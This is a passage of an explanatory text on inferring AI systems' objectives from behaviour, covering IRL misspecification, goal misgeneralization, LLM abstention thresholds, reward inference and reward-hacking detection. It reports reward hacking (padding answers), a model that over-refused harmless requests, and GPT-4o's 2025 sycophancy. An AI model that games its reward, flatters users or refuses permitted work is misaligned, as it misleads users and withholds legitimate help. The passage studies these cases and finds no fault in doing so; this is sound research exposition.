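Elliott and colleagues then examined forecasts of US output growth by 108 professional forecasters. Nearly 30 percent failed the test when it assumed symmetric loss, but only about 5 percent did when α was free, which is what chance alone would produce. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. Asymmetric loss is therefore a credible explanation, because forecasters wouldn't need extreme preferences to make such errors. As with the deficit forecasts, passing the test doesn't prove rationality.

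Evidence from outside the forecasts can help distinguish the two explanations. Another survey listed each forecaster's employer, and estimates of α were closer to 0.5 for academics than for forecasters in banking and industry. This fits the asymmetric-loss explanation, because academics have less reason to skew their forecasts. But there were only six academics, and Elliott and colleagues conclude that researchers need data on the losses that forecast errors cause.

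### When the decision model is slightly wrong

An observer who assumes a decision model will almost certainly get some detail of it wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much error this can cause in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

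A wrong β is harmless by this measure because it multiplies the whole inferred reward by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking. The carpet penalty depended on β only because the calculation held the step penalty at 1. If the observer sees enough different choices to estimate both penalties, assuming β = 2 when it is really 1 halves them both, so the carpet penalty is still 3.4 times the step penalty.

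Errors in the discount factor are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The same holds for errors about how actions lead from state to state.

Potential-based shaping is neutral only at the discount factor used to construct it. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 earns 1 for each step it stays in room A, so it always stays there. An observer who believes that γ is 0.91 could explain this with a reward that also gives 910 for entering room B, −90 for each step spent there and −1,000 for leaving. At γ = 0.91 the extra terms cancel, and staying in A is still best. At the true value of 0.9, they add up to 910 − 810 = 100 for moving to B and staying there, while staying in A is worth only 10, so the robot's actual behavior is not optimal under the inferred reward.

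Few observers would choose such an odd reward when a simple one fits. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates may avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward is still one of them. Their results concern the worst case, so they don't show how large the error usually is.

They also prove that no continuous decision model, including softmax, guarantees that a small error in the observed behaviour leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. However, their measure of reward error ignores the strength of preferences, so an error it counts as large may matter little. For example, it treats a robot that takes one route on 50.1 percent of trips and a robot that takes it on 49.9 percent as having opposite rewards, although each is nearly indifferent. Confusing the two hardly matters for predicting behaviour.

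According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried to reduce such errors by adding details such as hyperbolic discounting to the decision model by hand, or by learning the model from data. Learning it from the same behaviour used to infer the goal raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, unless the observer also has some cases in which the goal is known.

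### Experiments that separate the explanations

Observers of software can often do more than watch. Suppose someone makes the robot's detour four steps long instead of two. In a separate experiment, they leave the detour alone but mark the carpet on the robot's map. The table shows how often the robot would then take the long route under five explanations of the original 80 percent:

| Explanation | Longer detour | Carpet on the map |
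|---|---|---|
| β = 2, penalty 2.7 | 7% | 80% |
| β = 1, penalty 3.4 | 35% | 80% |
| β = 0.5, penalty 4.8 | 60% | 80% |
| Camera misses the carpet on 1 trip in 5, penalty 300 | 80% | 100% |
| Robot picks a route at random on 2 trips in 5, penalty 300 | 80% | 80% |

**Changing the stakes** separates the first three explanations, because the change in the robot's choices reveals β. In the last two, the errors don't change with the stakes, which suggests they don't come from weighing one bad outcome against another. The test is harder to interpret if the system can put more effort into important cases. It may then make fewer errors because it looks more carefully, as in the theory of costly learning.

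Supplying the missing information distinguishes the faulty camera from the random choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example involving people. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, though there is a small chance that Bob's is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but each explains the call when combined with a different belief.

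Showing Alice that Bob's hand is weaker would settle the question, because she will still call if she wants money and fold if she wants him to win. Reading the procedure she follows could also settle it, if the observer can tell what its parts refer to. Armstrong and Mindermann add that when people draw such conclusions about each other, they already rely on many normative assumptions, such as that Alice understands what she sees.

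A similar test works for an X-ray classifier that misses pneumonia visible only from the side. If it detects those cases when given side views, its objective wasn't the problem. If it still misses them, the cause could be a wrong objective or an inability to use the new images.

**Looking for the ability in other tasks** can help distinguish a wrong objective from a lack of ability. Suppose a chatbot approves a faulty calculation when the user presents it as their own work, but finds the mistake when the user attributes it to a stranger. The chatbot can evidently do the arithmetic, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the approval. This comparison works only if the two tasks are equally hard. Failure on both would not prove inability, since the same objective might cause both errors.

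**Separating a cue from the goal it used to coincide with** tests which of the two a system follows. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then put it elsewhere. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they often ran by the coin to the end of the level.

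Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a different goal from the one its developers intended. During training, an agent trying to reach the coin would have behaved the same way as one trying to reach the end. The agents handled the obstacles skillfully, so general incompetence is unlikely to explain why they missed the coin. But an agent might recognize a coin only when it is next to the end wall. One check is to remove a coin from the middle of a level. If the agent's path changes, it must have detected the coin.

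Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites these experiments as evidence that agents often don't adopt their training reward as their effective objective. He adds that a theory that could predict the effective objective from the training process would be an important advance. Without one, observers have to guess which cue to move, and someone who never thought of moving the coin would have seen only successful agents.

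### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

An observer who sees enough varied choices can try to estimate the objective and the decision model together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

The models played three games with a scripted partner. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and in every round each player chose a number from 0 to 10:

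- In the public goods game, a contribution raises the players' total earnings but costs the contributor more than it returns.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose much of what they kept if they contribute too little together.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

The choices also had stated effects on an environmental score. The prompt included the partner's strategy, so mistaken beliefs about the partner were less likely to explain the choices.

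The researchers described a model's preferences by the weights it gives to money, inequality and the environment, and by how it divides the money weight between itself and its partner. They made the sizes of the three weights sum to 1, because otherwise larger weights would have the same effect as a larger β. The decision model has five parts: β, discounting of later rounds, a chance of looking only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat the previous choice, and a chance of choosing at random.

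For each game, the researchers wrote 500 scenarios with different stakes, so that the preferences would often favour different actions. The models played 100 of these scenarios ten times each, which showed how much their choices varied when nothing else changed. The researchers also gave the models 24 written personas with different priorities, and set intended weights for 23 of them. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game, but the match was sometimes poor. For a persona that cared only about the environment, with an intended weight of 1, the estimated weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

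Estimating both the preferences and the decision model helped Abels and colleagues predict choices in scenarios they had held back. Their predictions were worse when they fixed the preferences at the intended weights and estimated only the decision model, and generally worse when they estimated the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice.

The estimates also helped predict choices in other games. The researchers applied the preferences and decision model estimated in one game to another without adjustment, and compared the predictions with those of an optimal player with the persona's intended preferences. The transferred estimates predicted the actual choice at least as often as the optimal player in most comparisons, and more often in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. They were slightly less accurate only in transfers to the common-pool dilemma for Qwen and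 from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game for Muse. Results for predicting overall outcomes were less consistent, and the predictions were worse in every transfer from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game.

One comparison came close to separating the models' preferences from their planning. Without a persona, the models showed about equal concern for their own and their partner's payoff in 15 simple choice tasks, but almost none for their partner's in the games. Even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, they earned more for themselves than the simple tasks predicted, which suggests that short-sighted planning doesn't fully explain the difference.

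Abels and colleagues concede that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. A model with every sign reversed would predict the same choices in all three games, and they exclude it in advance by requiring β to be zero or more. Their prior also favours near-optimal choices, a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Because they transferred the preferences and the decision model together, the successful predictions support the combination more than either part.

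### What behaviour reveals when the goal is known

If an observer knows a system's goal, the system's behaviour can reveal its beliefs. Suppose a medical system tries to cure as many patients as possible. It knows that treatment B cures 30 percent of all patients. Treatment A works only for patients with a certain gene. The observer varies the share of patients with the gene, tells the system the share each time, and finds that it switches from B to A when the share reaches 40 percent. At that share, the system must expect both treatments to cure the same number of patients, so it behaves as if A cured 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, of the patients with the gene. This is the method used for yes-or-no decisions, with the known and unknown quantities swapped.

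Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalizes this idea. They consider an agent that has a known goal, responds well to a wide range of changes in its environment, and knows which change has been made. By finding the points where the agent's choices switch, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of everything in the environment that affects the goal. If the agent always responds perfectly, the reconstruction is exact for nearly all environments of the kind they study. If the agent falls slightly short, the reconstruction's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem covers decisions that don't alter the environment, and it doesn't show that the agent stores such a model.

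The variety of changes is essential. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who sees the agent in only one environment. In their example, a medical system has learned the exact effects of two treatments, and the observer knows its goal and its past results. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all the past results perfectly, but the first treatment is better for the new patients under one model and the second is better under the other.

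The past results still limit what the system could believe. On a scale where each patient's outcome scores between 0 and 1, it could believe that the second treatment is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose. If it chooses one that harms the new patients, it may have the right goal but a false belief about blood pressure, even though it made no mistakes in the original environment.

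## What has been recovered from language models?

Researchers have recovered simple objectives from small language models they fine-tuned themselves. For models others trained, they have estimated narrower quantities, such as how confident a model must be before it answers a question, or how much risk it accepts in an investment.

### The penalty implied by guessing

Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". A model whose answer is right with probability p expects to score p − λ(1 − p) by answering. That beats abstaining when

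p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is the same as for yes-or-no decisions, with answering in place of saying yes. A model that answers whenever its confidence is at least 10 percent acts as if the penalty λ were 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11 points. A threshold of 50 percent implies a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent a penalty of 3, and 90 percent a penalty of 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading rewards guessing because it sets λ to zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times, yet its expected score is still higher than that of "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a grader can check whether a model abstains at the right point. (For a threshold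 of 75 percent the paper prints a penalty of 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement suggests it had low confidence in each one, and a model that answers at very low confidence behaves as if errors carried almost no penalty.

Wrong answers also have other causes. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can make such errors before anyone grades it. They expect a model trained only to imitate text to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong if 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes text in chunks of several letters. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out first and counted correctly. An observer who attributed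 the miscount to a low λ would mistake a lack of ability for an objective.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that an answer can count as wrong merely because the grader's list of accepted answers is incomplete. A model that is 95 percent confident in everything it writes will answer every question even if λ is 9, no matter how often it is wrong. As with other yes-or-no decisions, an observer therefore needs the model's confidence in each answer as well as its error rate.

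### Measuring the threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured that confidence separately. They gave several models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and no way to abstain, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. They rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions. Then they asked the original questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

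GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 percent, which implies a λ of about 3.3. GPT-4o appears to avoid guessing here, where the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. The estimate therefore doesn't show how the model treats errors when the prompt doesn't ask for caution.

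The switch from abstaining to answering was also gradual. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o would answer about 27 percent of the time even at a confidence of 57 percent. This helps explain why only 69 percent of its answers were correct. With a sharp threshold at 77 percent and accurate confidence, at least 77 percent of its answers would have been correct.

Multiple-choice questions also can't measure low penalties. With four options, the model's top choice is right at least a quarter of the time if its confidence is accurate, so a model with any λ below one third would answer every question. An observer could distinguish a λ of 0.11 from a λ of zero only with open questions, where confidence can fall below 10 percent.

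To test whether confidence drives the decision to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues intervened in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its internal activity on questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with its activity where it barely did. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and on 7 percent when pushed hardest towards high confidence. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to changed confidence and a quarter to a changed decision rule. This is good evidence for treating confidence and threshold as separate parts of the decision, although the intervention did not change confidence alone.

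It is less clear which measure of confidence to use. When the researchers asked the models how sure they were of their answers, their stated confidence correlated only weakly with the probabilities (0.3 to 0.4), but it helped predict abstention in all four models they analysed. If a model's decisions depend on both measures, a threshold estimated from only one is partly wrong.

### Stating the penalty and changing the reward

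A prompt can also state the penalty. The prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) deduct up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the maximum penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 99 percent confidence. Kumaran and colleagues instead stated the confidence threshold and varied it from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When it was 80 percent confident and the threshold was 46 percent, it still abstained half the time.

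The researchers suggest that such deviations reflect implicit penalties that differ between models. But Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original wording, abstaining less than 5 percent of the time until the stated threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100 percent. An observer using only the original wording would have inferred a much smaller penalty for the same model, so an apparent penalty may partly reflect a failure to follow a particular instruction.

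Grading rules can also affect the estimate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests open models under stated scoring rules, counts a reply as an abstention if it reaches its length limit before the model has finished reasoning. This convention is reasonable, but it can make a long-winded model look cautious.

A more direct test of Kalai and colleagues' account is to change the reward and see whether guessing changes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B, which rarely abstained even on questions it got wrong. The new reward was 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, the model abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5 percent of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This supports the claim that rewards for answering affect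 how much a model guesses, but it doesn't show that benchmarks caused the original guessing.

The result also shows that a training reward can differ from the objective an observer would infer. Under the new reward, abstaining earned as much as being right, so a model that maximized only this reward would never answer. Qwen3-8B still answered nearly half the PopQA questions because training also penalized it for moving away from its original behaviour. An observer who calculated a finite λ from its answers would be measuring the combined effect of the reward and that penalty.

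### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The same penalty makes it possible to infer a more detailed reward. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward while penalizing changes to its original behaviour. Let k be the strength of that penalty. If training finds the best solution, the probability of each reply changes according to

probability after ∝ probability before × exp(reward/k)

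Suppose a model gives a polite reply 20 percent of the time and a rude one 80 percent of the time before fine-tuning, and gives each half the time afterward. The polite reply has become 2.5 times as likely and the rude one 0.625 times as likely, and the first factor is 4 times the second. With k = 1, the reward for the polite reply must therefore be higher than the reward for the rude one by ln 4, or about 1.4. An observer who saw only the fine-tuned model would conclude that the two rewards were equal.

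*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this relation and shows what the relation leaves undetermined. As with people's comparisons of two answers, the data give only differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. The inferred reward also accounts only for what fine-tuning changed. If a model avoided insults equally before and after fine-tuning, the method would infer no reward for avoiding them.

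*Insights from the Inverse* (2025), by Joselowitz and colleagues, was one of the earlier attempts to infer rewards from language models. It used inverse reinforcement learning to try to reconstruct the models' training goals. In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), Bou, Patel and colleagues credit it with uncovering inconsistent preferences. They object that such work estimates a reward without determining which of the many rewards that fit is correct or testing whether the estimate is useful. All five researchers also worked on the earlier paper, so their study extends that research but is not an independent check of it.

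### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues wanted to measure how much uncertainty about the reward remained. Their main experiment had these steps:

1. They fine-tuned language models to produce less toxic text, using the score of an existing toxicity classifier as the reward.
2. They had the original and fine-tuned models continue the same prompts, usually for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). In each pair, they treated the fine-tuned model's text as the preferred one.
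3. They represented each text by a fixed list of numbers taken from the language model's internal states, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers.
4. They used Bayesian IRL with the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a probability distribution over the weights.
5. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.
6. They fine-tuned the original model again, this time on the inferred reward, and compared the result with training on the true one.

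They also repeated the inference with a reward for helpfulness. For two sizes of Meta's Llama model, the inferred rewards performed as follows:

| | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: pairs in which the fine-tuned model's text scored higher | 75% | 77% |
| Toxicity: chance of ranking a harmless text above a toxic one | 83% | 92% |
| Helpfulness: pairs in which the fine-tuned model's text scored higher | 73% | 73% |

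Guessing would get 50 percent in every row, so the inferred toxicity reward is informative, but it probably measures more than toxicity. Before fine-tuning, the models gave toxic continuations to roughly 12 to 26 percent of a set of high-risk prompts. Suppose a quarter of the original model's texts are toxic and none of the fine-tuned model's are. A reward that only separated toxic from harmless text would be right on that quarter of the pairs and at chance on the rest, for an accuracy of about 63 percent. Any accuracy above that may come from finer degrees of toxicity, since the classifier gives a continuous score, or from habits of wording that fine-tuning happened to change.

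### Is a narrower posterior closer to the truth?

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. In their approximation, this is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, so a lower number means less uncertainty. For the smaller Llama model, it fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five.

The drop looks enormous because it adds up small changes in many weights. If there are 2,048 weights, matching the length of the model's internal states, their variances fell by about 29 percent on average. With five rounds, the share of pairs ranked correctly was slightly lower (75.2 percent against 76.0), but the chance of ranking a harmless text above a toxic one rose from 80 to 83 percent.

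The cause of the narrowing is also unclear. Exact Bayesian calculations give the same posterior whether the pairs are processed in five rounds or all at once. If both versions used the same pairs, the difference must come from the approximation or from the longer fitting. If the single round used fewer pairs, the five-round posterior is narrower because it reflects more data.

In either case, a posterior can narrow around the wrong reward. Suppose the true reward penalizes insults, but every candidate reward depends only on length, and the fine-tuned model's replies happen to be shorter. More pairs will make the observer more certain that the reward favours brevity. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too restrictive for complex behaviour, and that poor features can hide what matters in a task.

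The researchers also report that uncertainty about a text's reward correlates at 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data, and take this as evidence that the method detects unfamiliar inputs. Much of that correlation follows from the arithmetic, because when the reward is a weighted sum, uncertainty in the weights has a greater effect on texts with more extreme features, which are also far from the average training text. Uncertainty is still useful as a warning. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, uncertainty ranked an altered case above an unaltered one 86 to 88 percent of the time, while the toxicity score was only slightly better than chance.

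The retraining experiment is a stronger test than the narrowing because training a model on a reward can expose serious gaps in it. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on the first-round reward, it produced meaningless fragments without toxic words, such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, its text was fluent and about as free of toxicity as after training on the true reward. But other rewards might have produced the same improvement, so this result doesn't establish that the inferred reward matches the classifier's score everywhere.

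### Whose failures?

In *Learning from Failures*, the same five researchers (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) propose another way to reduce the ambiguity. They argue that the most informative pairs are those the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They call these pairs failures, meaning failures of the inferred reward, not of the language model under study.

Suppose the inferred reward scores the fine-tuned model's text 2 points higher than the original model's in one pair, 0.1 points higher in another, and 0.5 points lower in a third. If the cutoff is a 0.2-point lead for the fine-tuned model's text, the last two pairs are failures. The algorithm adds a correction to the reward, trained only on the failed pairs, and requires a larger margin between the two scores in each. If toxicity labels are available, it also counts any text whose inferred reward contradicts its label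 as a failure.

Patel and colleagues report that the method reconstructed the reward more accurately than standard IRL, and that retraining on the reconstructed reward reduced toxicity nearly as much as training on the true one. They also prove that requiring a positive margin on the failures always shrinks the set of rewards that fit. This result is weaker than it sounds, because some of the excluded rewards may be scaled-down copies of rewards that remain. Dividing every weight in a reward by 100, for example, leaves its ranking of texts unchanged but may reduce a margin below the required size.

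The extra requirement can even exclude the true reward. A detoxified model sometimes writes the more toxic text of a pair, yet the method still labels that text as preferred. The true reward ranks the pair the opposite way, so it can't meet the requirement to match the label by a wide margin. The algorithm reduces this problem by treating the requirement as a penalty whose weight declines during training. Without other evidence, such as toxicity labels, it can't distinguish a pair that exposes a fault in the inferred reward from one with a misleading label.

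### Detecting reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues use an inferred reward to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task well. For example, if a reward model tends to give longer answers higher scores, a language model may learn to pad its answers.

The reconstruction method trains a neural network to score one reply from the fine-tuned model above four replies from the original model to the same prompt. If the fine-tuned model's reply scores 2 and the others score 0, the network assigns it a probability of e²/(e² + 4), about 65 percent. Unlike the weighted sums in the Alignment Auditor, this network can represent complicated rewards.

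To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The inferred rewards ranked 84 to 88 percent of pairs in the same order as the true ones, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89, though the abstract gives only the 0.89. They then trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' replies to those of the models trained on the true rewards in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons, so the two performed almost equally well.

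However, a model can reproduce the behaviour without an explicit reward. Direct preference optimization, a standard technique that trains directly on pairs of replies, matched the fine-tuned model slightly better. Beigi and colleagues say they value the separate reward because they can examine its parts, not because it gives the best imitation.

Researchers have analyzed reward models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a reward model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature raises or lowers the reward a reply receives. The researchers collected 100 to 500 replies already known to be examples of reward hacking and looked for features that contributed unusually much to those replies' rewards. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition, needless caveats and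 list-like padding.

Scoring replies by the total contribution of the suspicious features ranked a hacked reply above an ordinary one 86 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 58 to 79 percent for the known reward score or a simple rule for each kind of hacking. For padded answers, length alone reached 79 percent and the new method reached 88. The comparison favours the new method because it had seen examples of hacking. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same examples, which would show whether inferring a reward improves detection.

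A separate experiment gives better evidence that the features matter. When the researchers retrained a model that refused too many requests, with a penalty on its suspicious features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent. The model still refused about 90 percent of harmful requests. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited when nobody has anticipated the kind of hacking, because it needs known examples.

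The Alignment Auditor and IR³ experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers knew the reward and had the original model for comparison. Knowing the reward let them check their answers, but it also let them choose tasks suited to their methods. It would be harder to find several interacting goals in a larger model, or an objective that someone had deliberately hidden.

### Risk preferences from output probabilities

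The studies of fine-tuned models compare whole replies, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) restricts the model to a single token, the label of the investment it chooses. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. It then uses the softmax formula to turn the logits into probabilities and samples a token from them. Softmax is therefore the procedure that selects the token, whereas for people and robots it is an assumption about how they make mistakes. If a program makes the logits available, an observer can calculate the odds of each choice instead of estimating them from many samples.

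That the logits measure how good an investment is remains an assumption. Buchanan and Foster use the utility function

V = μ − ρ(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ the standard deviation of the return, and ρ the aversion to risk. Suppose investment A returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and investment B returns 8 percent with a standard deviation of 25. With ρ = 0.003, A has a utility of 4.6 and B of 5.9, so B is better. With ρ = 0.011, the values are 3.6 and 0.4, so A is better. The switch comes at a ρ of about 0.0053.

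The researchers gave seven open-weight models 680 such pairs, each in both orders, and fitted ρ to the differences in logits. For five proprietary models, they estimated ρ from repeated choices. All twelve were risk-averse, with ρ ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Under the formula, these two models would choose differently between investments A and B.

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices were consistent enough to reflect a utility function. All twelve models favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The models did badly on other tests. When both options were identical, several almost always chose the one with the same label. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by averaging the results from the two orders in which the options could be presented.

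Adding a third investment that was worse than the original two also changed the odds between them. The average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17 percent for the least affected model and a fifteenfold change for the most affected, Gemma 4 31B. The models' rankings may therefore be fairly stable while the strength of their preferences depends on which other options are available. This is a serious problem for any method that infers the size of a reward difference from choice probabilities.

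To check whether they could recover a known preference, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to two values of ρ and estimated them from investments it had not seen in training:

| Target ρ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The estimates are close to the targets, but both targets are about four standard errors away, so the paper is wrong to place them within the 95 percent confidence intervals. The more important limitation is that the researchers fitted the same utility formula that fine-tuning had used to set the logits. The test shows that the method can find such a preference when it exists, but it doesn't show that the other models have one.

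For the seven models with public weights, the formula explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the differences between logits, so it approximates their choices between these investments well. The models had to choose without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the same preferences would persist if a model could reason before choosing or faced a different kind of economic decision.

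## Can a system's errors show what its operator wants?

A system's errors can show what its operator wants only if the operator chose, tuned or knowingly kept whatever produced them. Without evidence of that, the errors are evidence only about the system's effective objective. If a hospital bought a pneumonia detector without knowing that it used a 99-to-1 weighting, the detector's false alarms would reveal nothing about the hospital's priorities. The inference would be much stronger if the hospital had compared several thresholds and picked the one in use, or had received complaints about false alarms and changed nothing.

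A system can also have more than one operator. The company that builds a detector, the hospital that buys it and the doctors who act on it may want different things. Similarly, the Fed's staff forecasts may reflect the staff's incentives rather than the committee's.

### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They obtained its risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the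 programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. Yet Black and White patients with equal scores had similar medical costs the following year. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

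The score was therefore miscalibrated across groups for illness but roughly calibrated for cost, which suggests that its effective objective was to predict cost. Illness and cost diverge because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients.

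The researchers could confirm the inference because they knew the training target, total medical spending. An outsider with the same scores, diagnoses and bills could have reached the same conclusion, but only if they had thought to test cost. Another target closely tied to cost might also have passed the test.

It's harder to say what the developer wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three algorithms of their own on different targets and compared the patients each one placed in the top 3 percent:

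| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms predict all the outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy could have chosen cost as the target without noticing the effect on Black patients. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar ones. Because predicting cost was standard across the industry, we can infer little about one company's motives from it. But the programmes were partly meant to save money, so some buyers may have wanted exactly what the algorithm delivered.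 The errors alone don't show whether the developer used cost as a stand-in for need or cared about cost itself.

The company's response is better evidence of what it wanted. When the researchers contacted it, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This suggests that the company had not wanted the disparity. However, this was a trial, and the paper describes only a plan to include such improvements in a future version.

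Doctors had the final say for most patients, but their decisions had little effect on the share of Black patients enrolled. That share was 19.2 percent. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing the sickest among them 26.9 percent. The doctors may not have known what the score's target was, so this doesn't show that they approved of it.

Later researchers have confirmed that the target matters. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a different measure of differences between patient groups. Among high-risk patients, it found a clear gap between Black and White patients when cost defined risk, but no significant gap when chronic conditions did. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to study the choice of inputs, which a developer also controls.

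### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Nearly all these errors favor what a user might like to hear, so an observer would infer that the model's effective objective gives a lot of weight to the user's approval.

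OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) largely supports this inference. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said that changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed.

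An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the ratings have a fifth of the total weight, the honest reply wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they have two fifths, the flattering reply wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. The preferred reply changes when the ratings' weight passes one third. An observer who saw the change could infer that the weight had passed that point, but not whether anyone intended the result.

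OpenAI says it did not want GPT-4o to be sycophantic. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27, 2025, and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

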